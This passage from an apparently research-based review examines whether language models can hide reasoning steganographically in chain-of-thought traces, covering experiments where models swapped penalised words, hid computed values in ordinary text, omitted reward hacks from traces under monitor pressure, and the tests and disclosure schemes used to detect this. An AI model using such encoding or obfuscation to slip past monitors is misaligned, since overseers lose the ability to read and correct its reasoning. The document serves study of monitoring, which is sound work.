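To test this, they hid random strings of bits in answers to general requests and maths questions, had GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrase the answers, and tried to recover the bits. They hid the bits with purpose-built programs, which they expected to do this better than the models of the time. Some methods hid many bits in an answer, but almost all of them preserved fewer than 2 bits after paraphrasing, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text.

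A kilobyte is roughly 170 English words, and 3 bits can distinguish eight possibilities. The election year in the demonstration needed a little over 4 bits, so a one-kilobyte paraphrased trace would usually be too short to carry even that one value, which the model had hidden in a single sentence.

The defence, which used GPT-3.5 Turbo to paraphrase GPT-4, added about 5% to the cost at 2023 prices, but would have made answers take about 50% longer. The paraphrased maths solutions were nearly as good as the originals, while answers to general requests lost about 8% on the researchers' quality measure.

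Paraphrasing works less well when the text contains choices that a weaker model can't safely redo. Roger and Greenblatt's examples include a large prime number in a cryptographic program and the order of two function calls. A weak model may suspect that the order carries a message but not know whether the program would still work with the calls swapped. The two models in their experiments also differed only modestly in ability. With a wider gap, the paraphrase might lose much more of the original's quality.

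### Which tasks need written steps

A model does not need to disguise steps it can carry out internally. Baherwani and colleagues call such internal computation invisible reasoning and distinguish it from steganography, which hides reasoning in the text. The more steps a model can carry out internally, the fewer tasks satisfy the first premise.

Schulz and colleagues had to deal with this when they chose the hidden calculations for their experiments. In one, the model tracks a switch that starts at 0 and is either kept or changed at each step. After "change, keep, change, change", the states are 1, 1, 0 and 1. Tracking the switch is a form of modular addition, which a transformer can do without a reasoning trace, and the strongest models could nearly always give the final state of a ten-step sequence immediately.

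Another calculation is a version of the shell game, in which the model tracks a ball hidden under one of five cups through a series of moves. This is a form of composing permutations, which seems to require sequential steps, so on a long enough sequence the model has to write down the ball's position. Theory doesn't give that length for a particular model, so even here a correct answer doesn't prove that the model used its text.

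The prediction therefore applies only to tasks that are too long for a model to do internally but simple enough for it to do while disguising its reasoning. The penalty on visible steps is easier to establish, since developers have put pressure on reasoning traces both deliberately and by accident. The remaining two premises concern what models can do and what training can find.

### Swapping the penalised words

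In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train small models on three tasks and penalised traces that contained forbidden strings. The monitor was a simple text search, and the final prompts did not suggest a way round it.

The researchers first banned the multiplication sign on multiplication problems, and the model used a word for it. When they banned the obvious words, the model switched to a different symbol. They then banned about 70 alternatives, and it used a character that resembled the multiplication sign but was not on the list.

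The second task was to track which side of a coin was up through a series of flips. The prompt gave the starting side and whether each flip landed on the same side as the one before. When penalized for naming the sides, the model learned to use letters with no obvious connection to either. To test whether its answers depended on these letters, the researchers wrote the first one into the trace, always using the same letter. Accuracy fell from 98% to about 55%. A fixed letter is wrong for about half of the problems, so this is roughly the accuracy expected if the model used the letter to work out its answer. When the researchers started the trace in the same way but left the letter out, accuracy stayed at 98%.

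Only one of the three final runs on the coin task converged on a full solution. Models learned faster when the prompt suggested a substitute or when they were given successful examples, so the main obstacle seems to have been finding the solution rather than using it.

In the third task, a 7-billion-parameter model answered questions about what the characters in a story knew or believed, and was penalized for using the characters' names. It started replacing names with nicknames, initials and general nouns, including names it had not seen in training. Its scores stayed roughly the same. Skaf and colleagues worry that a mild penalty, such as one on swearing, could similarly teach a model to disguise more dangerous reasoning later.

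The evidence for that worry is thin. A habit of avoiding names would naturally extend to new names, which is a much smaller step than going from swear words to dangerous plans. The researchers didn't test whether the model relied on the substitutes to do this task. Some of the published traces also look more confused than encoded, such as one in which the model discusses whether "Mixology" is a person.

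Skaf and colleagues call a trace steganographic if the monitor can't detect the reasoning and the model uses particular tokens in the trace to solve the task. The coin traces meet both conditions. The first condition depends on the monitor, though, and a text search is a very weak monitor. A person who read a few of the coin traces would soon work out what the letters meant.

Later authors therefore use other names for this behaviour. Karpov (2026), in *NEST*, calls it ciphered reasoning, in which symbols change their meaning but the text doesn't pretend to be about something else. Karpov's definition of steganography requires that the act of hiding also be hidden. Schulz and colleagues classify the result as encoded reasoning, which is somewhat awkward because they define encoded reasoning as illegible but describe these traces as legible.

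Their narrower definition fits the 2023 prediction better, because Roger and Greenblatt were concerned about text that looks ordinary. But Skaf and colleagues' experiment is still relevant to that prediction, because it shows that a model can learn a substitute for penalised words during training without help, and then rely on it.

### Asking models to reason in disguise

The simplest test of whether a model can reason steganographically is to ask it to. Schulz and colleagues gave eight frontier models an ordinary request, a hidden calculation and a method for recording the intermediate results in the answer. They turned off the models' reasoning traces, so the models could write only in the answer. Another model, GPT-5-mini, rated each answer from 1 to 10 on how much it contained material that seemed to serve an unrelated purpose. The researchers counted answers that scored 3 or less as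 covert.

When the prompt supplied the values to hide, several models could record them accurately and covertly. Gemini 3.5 Flash got 87% of the values right with an average suspicion score of 1.2. When the models had to calculate the values, almost none could record them both accurately and covertly. They typically got the first few values right and then did no better than chance. Schulz and colleagues think the models worked out those first values internally and then wrote them down, which is hidden messaging rather than hidden reasoning. On the shell game, no model gave the right final answer more often when it hid its reasoning than when it answered immediately.

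Karpov found much the same in a separate study. He tested five Claude and GPT models on arithmetic, equations and mazes, and set the difficulty so that each model usually solved the problems with ordinary written reasoning and usually failed without it. An attempt counted as a success only if the hidden answer was correct, the monitor didn't notice it, and the model could not solve the problem either immediately or after writing 400 full stops. The success rate never exceeded 11% for any combination of model and task, and was usually zero.

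Models could do at least as well by writing meaningless full stops as by reasoning covertly. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 128 problems with this filler that it failed to solve covertly, and there were no problems that it solved only covertly. GPT-5.4-mini had the smallest gap, with 14 problems solved only with filler and 11 solved only covertly.

Karpov also tested 34 models on hiding a given sequence of numbers, a task that required no calculation. Claude Opus 4.5 hid sequences of eight single-digit numbers perfectly, and the monitor detected about 1% of its attempts with single-digit numbers. Its accuracy was lower with multi-digit numbers and fell steeply as the sequences grew longer. Within the Claude Opus family, average accuracy rose from 43% for Opus 4 to 55% for Opus 4.5, so the ability to hide messages appears to be improving.

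Refusals make the results for some models hard to interpret, because a refusal is not evidence that a model lacks the ability being tested. Claude Opus 4.7 returned empty answers in Karpov's preliminary test, and Schulz and colleagues left Claude models out of most of their prompting experiments because they often refused. In 6 of 644 attempts, GPT-5.2 refused to hide anything and then partly did so.

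One earlier result had seemed to be stronger evidence of steganographic reasoning. In 2025, Zolkowski and colleagues asked GPT-4.5 to keep track of a direction through several moves while answering an unrelated question. The model was right 75.6% of the time when told to disguise its working and 72.1% of the time without that instruction. They took this as an early sign of hidden reasoning.

OpenAI has since retired GPT-4.5, so Schulz and colleagues repeated the test on seven models of similar ability. Two improved, but at least half of the improvement came from the instructions, which happened to explain the hidden task more fully than the ordinary prompt did. The remaining improvement held up in a larger test, with gains of about 4 and 5 percentage points. Decoding the answers gave results no better than chance, so the answers didn't contain the hidden directions. Schulz and colleagues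 suspect that the instruction led the models to work through the moves one at a time without recording them.

### Training models to do it

Prompting can miss an ability that training would bring out, so Schulz and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, with reinforcement learning on the switch task over five steps. The prompt explained how to hide the values, and the reward depended on how many of them the model recorded correctly and how innocent the answer looked.

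Encoded reasoning reached near-perfect accuracy almost immediately, and messaging did so within about 100 training steps. Steganographic reasoning was still at 69% after 760 steps. A model that gets the first two of five values right and guesses the rest would average 70%, and accuracy was indeed near chance from the third value on.

The results were similar when the model invented its own method of hiding the values. Encoded reasoning reached 98% accuracy and messaging 99%, but steganographic reasoning levelled off between 54% and 59%, compared with 50% for guessing.

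Reinforcement learning can only reward behaviour that the model produces, so these failures could mean that the model was unable to reason steganographically or that it never discovered how. SFT removes this uncertainty by showing the model correct examples. The table gives the number of SFT steps before a model recorded 95% of the values correctly, for a running sum and for the shell game.

| Model | Sum, messaging | Sum, reasoning | Shell game, messaging | Shell game, reasoning |
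|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,200 | 700 | Not by 1,400 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 | 500 | 2,300 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1,000 | Not by 10,000 | 800 | 1,900 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | Not by 21,000 | 1,900 | Not by 19,000 |
| Inkling | 1,000 | Not by 2,000 | Not tested | Not tested |

Encoded reasoning never took more than 200 steps. Steganographic reasoning succeeded in six of the eleven model-task combinations, where it took 2.4 to 20 times as many steps as messaging.

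Two of the five failures are very weak evidence because the researchers stopped Qwen on the shell game and Inkling on the sum after twice as many steps as messaging had needed, and none of the successful runs had finished by that point either. This matters especially for Inkling, the largest model in the comparison, because its result is the study's main evidence that the difficulty persists at larger scale. The other three failures are stronger evidence because those runs lasted about ten times as long as messaging had taken, although Qwen needed twenty times as long to succeed on the sum.

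Qwen's run on the sum also shows that testing a model partway through training can make it look further from learning a skill than it is. Qwen didn't get any complete sequence right until step 4,300, and its accuracy was still below 10% at around step 9,500. Within about 900 more steps, it was above 90%.

Schulz and colleagues suggest that steganographic reasoning is difficult because of how much the model has to do in one pass through its layers. For messaging, it has to record a value while writing a sensible answer. For encoded reasoning, it has to read the last value, work out the next one and record that, but the text needn't make sense. Steganographic reasoning requires the model to do all three steps while also writing sensible text. This explanation fits the finding that models learn both component skills easily but the combination slowly or not at all, though the study wasn't designed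 to test it.

### A convenient cover task

The results were very different when the visible task was a knapsack problem, where the goal is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. The prompt was to try many random combinations and report the best. Because these combinations are supposed to be arbitrary, the model can encode information in its choices without making the answer look worse.

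With only a prompt and a few examples, GPT-5.5 followed the switch through 24 steps and recorded nearly every value correctly. Its final answer was right 92% of the time, compared with 46%, about chance, when it answered immediately. The other eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5, fell to chance well before the end. Reinforcement learning on a nine-step version raised Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's accuracy from chance to 100% in about 20 training steps.

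That run rewarded every hidden value, which no real training process would do. Schulz and colleagues therefore rewarded only the final answer, again with a deduction for looking suspicious. The 35-billion-parameter model stayed at chance. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B reached 100% accuracy by step 30, and its hidden values also became accurate, although the training did not reward them.

Of the experiments, this one comes closest to the 2023 prediction that a model would disguise its reasoning because doing so earns it a better result. But the prompt described the disguise, so the model didn't invent it. The disguise also wasn't very good. Its suspicion score averaged 5.2 and was falling, but when training stopped it was still around 4, above the researchers' limit for covert text.

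To check whether the successful models were using the hidden values, Schulz and colleagues changed one value partway through and let the model continue. A model that reads its own text should carry the error forward. The two knapsack runs trained with reinforcement learning did so for 84% and 71% of the later values. Some SFT models corrected errors introduced near the beginning, which suggests that they could work out the first three or four values internally. Errors introduced later usually carried forward or led to values that matched neither the original calculation nor the altered one. Schulz and colleagues consider this good but not conclusive evidence that the models were reasoning through the text.

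If the explanation about workload is right, the knapsack problem is easier because the visible text has so little to do. An AI agent's ordinary work also contains many choices that hardly matter, such as variable names in a program, and Schulz and colleagues recommend that monitors pay particular attention to them. A paraphraser may leave some of these choices unchanged because changing them is risky. Paraphrasing, the defence Roger and Greenblatt tested, could therefore be least effective where steganographic reasoning is easiest.

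### Why no production model is known to do this

Schulz and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that nobody had observed steganographic reasoning in a production model. No public report of a case seems to have appeared since. *Detecting Steganographic Reasoning Capability via Transfer Learning Effects*, a later post by Shiromani, Schulz and others, still treats steganographic reasoning as something that would undermine monitoring if a model could do it. Karpov cites documented real-world attempts by AI systems to communicate steganographically, but these are not examples of steganographic reasoning.

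The absence of known cases is weaker evidence against steganographic reasoning than it would be against most kinds of misbehaviour, because a successful case would look like ordinary text and outsiders rarely see the raw traces of closed models. Lanham and colleagues looked for hidden content in 2023 by paraphrasing the reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter model, and Roger later looked for it by training Claude 3.7 on paraphrased reasoning. Neither found signs of it. Karpov regards both results as weak evidence that models don't reason this way.

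Schulz and colleagues list three possible explanations: training puts little direct pressure on traces, models have little control over what they write there, or the skill is hard to learn.

Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* describes direct evidence that models have little control over their reasoning traces. In an OpenAI-led study, researchers asked 13 reasoning models to change their traces in particular ways, such as by avoiding certain words. The models succeeded in between 0.1% and about 15.4% of cases, depending on the model. This makes it unlikely that a current model could disguise its reasoning just by deciding to. It does less to explain why training hasn't produced disguised reasoning, since Skaf and colleagues' models changed their traces under a penalty without being asked to. It also can't explain the failures that Schulz and colleagues observed, because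 their models were made to write in the answer instead of the trace.

Weak pressure must be part of the explanation, because a model that can reason openly without penalty has nothing to gain from disguising its reasoning. But models that did come under pressure found easier ways to avoid being penalized. They swapped the forbidden words when the check was a text search, and OpenAI's model stopped mentioning its hacks when the check was a language model that read for intent. The 2023 argument therefore also depends on an unstated premise, that nothing simpler would earn the same reward. Training reinforces whatever works first, and steganographic reasoning is probably one of the last things a model would find.

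The experiments most directly support the explanation that steganographic reasoning is difficult, at least in ordinary text. Models failed even when researchers told them what to do, gave them a disguise and rewarded every correct step, and the hidden calculations were far simpler than planning a cyberattack. The evidence has gaps, though, because the researchers couldn't afford reinforcement learning on frontier models and tested those only by prompting. The methods they chose for hiding information may also have been unusually hard to learn. On the knapsack problem, only the more capable model succeeded, both when prompted and when rewarded only for the final answer.

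When the visible task is full of arbitrary choices, difficulty can't explain the lack of known cases of steganographic reasoning, because GPT-5.5 could already reason this way in such tasks when prompted. The remaining explanations are that training has given models little incentive to hide their reasoning, that they had simpler ways to avoid a penalty, or that nobody has noticed it happening.

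## How to tell drift, obfuscation and hidden encoding apart

Four questions help to explain a puzzling trace. Can a reader follow the text? Does changing the text change the answer? Does it leave out something the model's behaviour shows? Does it appear to be about another topic?

Text that readers misread or can't follow suggests drift. A readable trace that leaves out what the model did suggests obfuscation, especially if training penalised traces for mentioning it. To count as hidden encoding, the text must appear to be about something else, and the model must rely on its wording to reach the answer. There is a test for each, but both positive and negative results can mislead.

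### The tests and their limits

To test whether people can follow a trace, a researcher can show it to several readers separately and ask each what the odd passage means. The readers also need to see the task. In a forum discussion of OpenAI's experiment, *OpenAI Detecting Misbehavior in Frontier Reasoning Models*, one commenter wondered whether the penalised model was using a steganographic scheme, because its trace contained the word "depurate" (to cleanse), which seemed unrelated to programming. According to a later comment, the trace made more sense on rereading and had been hard to follow largely for lack of context. Readers may also fail because they don't know a language or because a faulty server garbled the text. Even if they all agree on a meaning, it may be wrong.

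To test whether the text affects the answer, researchers remove it, replace it or change a value in it. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, turned removal, replacement and paraphrasing into scores. If the model's original answer has probability p after the original trace and q after the change, the score for removal or replacement is

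(ln p − ln q) / −(ln p + ln q)

If removing the trace lowers the answer's probability from 0.9 to 0.1, the score is about 0.91. If the probability stays the same, the score is 0. The paraphrasing score has the opposite sign, so a negative value means rewording the trace made the answer less likely. The combination of results should depend on what the model is doing.

| What the model is doing | Remove the trace | Swap in a trace from an unrelated task | Paraphrase the trace |
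|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning openly | Answer less likely | Answer less likely | Little change |
| Reasoning in a private code | Answer less likely | Answer less likely | Answer less likely |
| Computing internally while it writes | Answer less likely | Little change | Little change |
| Justifying an answer it already had | Little change | No firm prediction | No firm prediction |

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to show each of these behaviours on three kinds of puzzle. Each score generally detected the intended problem, but on one puzzle the paraphrasing signal weakened late in training. The scores can also exaggerate small changes when the model is confident. If paraphrasing lowers the model's confidence from 0.99 to 0.9, the score is about −0.83, but a larger fall from 0.9 to 0.5 gives −0.74.

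Researchers trained the models in this experiment to have these problems. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) raises a similar concern about checks on faithfulness tests in general, because what these checks count as a faithful trace still depends on particular constructed tasks. Removing a trace can also lower accuracy just because the model isn't used to answering without one. If accuracy doesn't fall, the model may still have used the trace but been able to work out the same thing internally.

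To find omissions, a researcher compares the trace with the model's edits, tool calls and answer. A mismatch shows that the trace is incomplete, but not whether the model reasoned about the missing part. Even if everything the researcher checked matches, the trace may omit other behaviour.

It is harder to show that a trace has left out an influence, such as a hint in the prompt. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, by Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, explains why removing the hint and checking whether the answer changes can't settle individual cases. Models choose tokens partly at random, so the answer may change by chance. Two runs with the hint could even produce identical traces and then differ once the hint is removed, so the same text would get opposite labels. Researchers can estimate how often the hint matters across many runs, but they can't tell from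 this which runs it affected.

Paraphrasing the chain of thought tests whether the model relies on something beyond the text's ordinary meaning. Performance can drop after paraphrasing under either semantic drift or hidden encoding. For example, if "watchers" has come to mean graders, a paraphraser that changes it to "night staff" will lose the meaning the model was using. To tell the two apart, someone has to judge whether the text looks like a cover for another topic. Performance may also drop because the paraphraser left out a number the model needed. If paraphrasing has no effect, hidden content may still survive in choices the paraphraser didn't change.

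### Four hard cases

Readers can follow a sentence about "watchers" in o3's traces but may disagree about who the watchers are. To test this, a researcher could replace the word with "graders" in one copy of the trace and "plant inspectors" in another, then let the model continue from each. If only "plant inspectors" changed what the model did, "watchers" probably meant graders. Outsiders can't run this test because they can't edit o3's raw traces.

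Changing the incentives provides less direct evidence. OpenAI ran its quiz in two versions, one in which a high score would block the model's deployment and one in which a low score would. Reasoning about being evaluated increased during training only in the first version, where the model had a reason to underperform. This suggests that the reasoning depends on the incentives, though it doesn't show what "watchers" means in a given sentence. Semantic drift fits this case best, because the model writes about oversight rather than omitting it, and nothing suggests that the text hides another topic. In a particular trace, however, "watchers" may mean people in the story.

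A run of "disclaim disclaim" fails the reading test. Because it doesn't look like innocent text about something else, it isn't steganographic reasoning in Schulz and colleagues' narrow sense, but it could still be encoded reasoning, which needs no disguise. The run is clearly a form of drift, but we don't know whether it contributes to the answer, because outsiders can't remove or replace the words here either.

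When a model writes a fluent trace and then hacks a test, the main evidence comes from comparing the trace with the model's actions. If the trace discusses fixing a counter but the model then deletes the check on that counter, the trace has left something out. One participant in the forum discussion suggested that a hack this simple needs no written reasoning. If so, removing or paraphrasing the trace would not change the hack.

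A single trace of this kind can't establish obfuscation, because the model may never have written about the hack in the first place. Baker and colleagues had better evidence because they compared training with and without the monitor's penalty. Their comparison supports calling the penalised run as a whole obfuscated reward hacking, but it doesn't show whether the traces contained a hidden plan.

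The last case is an English trace with the Chinese word for "at least" in the middle of a calculation. A bilingual reader can follow it, and replacing the word with its translation tests whether the model needs the Chinese. If the answer stays the same, this is ordinary language mixing. If accuracy falls, the model may work better with the Chinese word, or the edit may have disrupted its usual way of writing, so the drop doesn't show that the word had a secret meaning. It is harder to tell when the translation makes no sense in context, because the word could then be noise or have acquired a new meaning.

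Even the result of the reading test depends on who is reading. Davies and Bearman propose rating how legible a trace is to a person who has the same language skills as the user and no outside help. By that standard, the Chinese word makes the trace less legible for a user who reads only English, even if an automated monitor can process it easily.

### What "deliberate" adds

The blog post *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* describes o3's traces as "clearly optimized for illegibility" to overseers, which implies that something selected for traces they couldn't read. There is little evidence that this happened with o3. Its odd words were more common on science questions than in alignment tests, where concealment would have been more useful.

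A penalty can select for concealment even if the model doesn't plan to hide anything. If birds eat the pale moths on a dark tree and miss the dark ones, the surviving moths are well hidden, though none of them decided to hide. Training against a monitor can likewise favour hacks that the chain of thought doesn't mention. The developer loses the same information whether or not the model understands that anyone is reading its reasoning.

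Knowing whether a model intends to conceal its reasoning helps predict what it will do next. A model with a fixed habit of leaving out hacks should keep doing so whether or not it thinks someone is reading. A model that conceals them deliberately should do so more when it expects a reader, and might change its method when the monitor changes. One could test this by telling some copies of the model that a monitor reads their traces and telling others that nobody does. A difference would not prove intent, because the model could have learned a habit triggered by any mention of a monitor. Reading the trace can't settle the question either, since OpenAI could not read the reason for o3's misaligned actions directly from its traces.

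Deliberate concealment also requires control over what goes into the trace. Davies and Bearman collect recent developer reports on this control. OpenAI found substantially more control in GPT-6 Astra than in GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic found slightly more in Claude Mythos 5.1 than in Claude Mythos Preview with the most effective prompt. Google DeepMind found that Gemini 4 Argon had no more control than Gemini 3.1 Pro after adjusting for trace length. These results concern what models can do when prompted, not whether they hide anything on their own. But they make it less safe to assume that a model couldn't hide its reasoning if it had a reason to.

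### What a clean trace is worth

Suppose a model hacks in 5% of its runs and a monitor wrongly flags 1% of honest runs. Out of 10,000 runs, 500 are hacks, and the monitor leaves 9,405 of the 9,500 honest runs unflagged. An unflagged trace is then stronger evidence of an honest run the more of the 500 hacks the monitor catches.

| Hacks caught | Hacks missed | All unflagged runs | Chance that an unflagged run is a hack |
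|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 9,455 | 0.5% |
| 10% | 450 | 9,855 | 4.6% |
| 1% | 495 | 9,900 | 5.0% |

If the monitor detects 90% of hacks, a clean trace lowers the chance of a hack from 5% to about 0.5%. If obfuscation reduces detection to 10%, a clean trace lowers the chance only to about 4.6%. At 1% detection, the monitor flags hacks and honest runs equally often, so the chance stays at 5% after a clean trace.

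The total number of alarms can be even more misleading. With 90% detection, the monitor flags 450 hacks and 95 honest runs, for a total of 545. After obfuscation, it flags 50 hacks and the same 95 honest runs, for a total of 145. A developer who still believed that the monitor caught 90% of hacks would infer from the 145 alarms that the model now hacked in only about 0.5% of runs, a drop of nine-tenths, although the hacking rate had not changed.

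To tell these situations apart, the developer needs to find a set of hacks without using the monitor, for instance through hidden tests, and measure how many of them the monitor catches. The developer has to repeat this measurement after training, because the old detection rate no longer applies if the traces have changed. The rate also holds only for hacks like those in the set, so a monitor that catches 90% of hacks that delete tests may catch far fewer of those that fake libraries.

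### Five conditions for monitoring

No single test of a trace can establish that monitoring works. In November 2026, Davies and Bearman published a revised proposal for what developers should disclose about monitoring. They treat it as a chain of five conditions and give at least one indicator for each.

| Condition | What developers would disclose | What could break it |
|---|---|---|
| The trace exists, and the model needs it for complex reasoning | Raw traces and relevant details of the architecture, for qualified outsiders | Reasoning in internal states |
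| People can read it | A legibility score from 0 to 4 | Language drift |
| It reflects the model's actual computation | Results from several kinds of faithfulness test | Obfuscation, hidden encoding or justification after the fact |
| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | The share of harmful behaviour that escapes it | A weak monitor, or one that accepts the model's excuses |
| The trace adds something to monitoring actions alone | Results for monitors that see actions only, the trace only, or everything | Uninformative traces, or better monitoring of actions |

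If several indicators get worse together, the earliest broken condition shows where monitoring first failed. For example, if a trace becomes unreadable, the monitor will probably also miss more harm. Improving the monitor might help, but it would not make the trace readable.

This scheme gives language drift its own condition but puts both obfuscation and hidden encoding under faithfulness. Davies and Bearman therefore want several tests instead of one overall score: adding hints to the prompt to detect justification after the fact, removing or altering reasoning text to detect parts the model doesn't use, and paraphrasing the text to detect steganography. None of these tests directly compares a trace with a hack, so an obfuscated hack might show up only in the next indicator, the share of harmful behaviour that escapes the monitor.

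Davies and Bearman chose the indicators from 21 candidates, which they scored from 1 to 5 on informativeness and four measures of practicality. They left out training pressure on the trace because it scored highest for informativeness but lowest for how easily outsiders could verify it. Without it, outsiders might learn that a trace omits hacks but not whether training taught the model to omit them. The verdict of obfuscation for the fluent trace is based on that information.

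Davies and Bearman found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all fully disclose how much the trace adds to monitoring actions, and partly disclose the other four indicators. They take this as evidence that full disclosure is feasible, though for those four indicators the evidence is only partial disclosure. They also let developers choose their own tests, which makes it harder to train a model to do well on a particular one. But results from different companies may then remain hard to compare, a problem Davies and Bearman identify in current reports.

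Disclosure doesn't prevent a decline either. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor and released it anyway. The five conditions also don't cover whether the monitor is running. OpenAI has said its trace monitor would probably have caught the agents involved in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, if it had been switched on.

### When the model needs its trace but the monitor still fails

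Davies and Bearman treat a model's need for its trace as one condition among several. Emmons and colleagues gave it more weight in 2025, arguing that earlier failures of monitoring occurred where the model could have answered without a trace, and that a trace becomes monitorable once the model needs it. In October 2026, Bürger and colleagues replied that a model can need its trace for the task without needing it for whatever the monitor is looking for. They distinguish four levels, which they illustrate with reward hacking:

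- At level 0, the model may not need the trace at all, because both the task and the hack are simple.
- At level 1, it needs the trace to understand the task and realise that it can't solve it, but can then decide to hard-code the expected answers without writing anything more.
- At level 2, the possibility of cheating influences the necessary reasoning at various points, but the model never devotes a step to it.
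- At level 3, planning the hack takes many consecutive steps of its own.

They looked for failures at the lower levels using harmless tasks, such as diagnosing thyroid disease from 22 facts about a patient. They removed one fact at a time and compared how often the model, Qwen3-8B, gave the correct diagnosis. As in OpenAI's intervention tests, the difference gives a minimum for the share of correct answers that the fact influenced. If that minimum is 20% for the patient's sex, and only 1% of the reasoning traces behind the correct answers use that fact, the monitorability score is 1 / 20, or 0.05.

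They kept only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without a trace, to make sure it needed one. In these cases, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and a field labelled "query on thyroxine" (a thyroid hormone) influenced at least 24%. The traces often restated the patient's details at the start but almost never used either fact in the reasoning.

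The researchers also tested whether the two facts affected the answer separately from the trace, as they would at level 1. They took traces written without one of the facts, found the point where the model had settled on an answer, and added the missing fact to the prompt while keeping the trace and its internal representation unchanged. Adding the patient's sex this way produced only about 7% of its full effect, and adding the thyroxine field produced about 14%. Most of the influence therefore had to come through the reasoning in the trace, even though the trace didn't mention it.

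These failures need not involve drift, obfuscation or hidden encoding. Normal laboratory values may differ between men and women, and Bürger and colleagues suggest that a model could use the right range for the patient without saying so, as a doctor might. The patient's sex might also bias the reasoning slightly at many points, or the model might consider it without writing it down. Their experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

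The models were fairly small, with at most 31 billion parameters, and the tasks involved no misbehaviour. The score does not penalise false alarms, so a model could get full marks by listing every fact as an influence on its answer. The score also treats any fact with a measurable effect as important enough to belong in the trace, although the fact may have changed only some close decisions.

The results don't rule out a narrower version of Emmons and colleagues' claim. Bürger and colleagues expect traces to become monitorable at level 3 if the monitored behaviour takes enough consecutive steps. They expect this only if training hasn't put direct pressure on the trace, the model has little control over what it writes, and the text remains legible. They think Emmons and colleagues' experiments, in which monitoring worked almost perfectly, probably reached that level. A long cyberattack might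 reach it too, but a decision to hard-code two test results probably would not.
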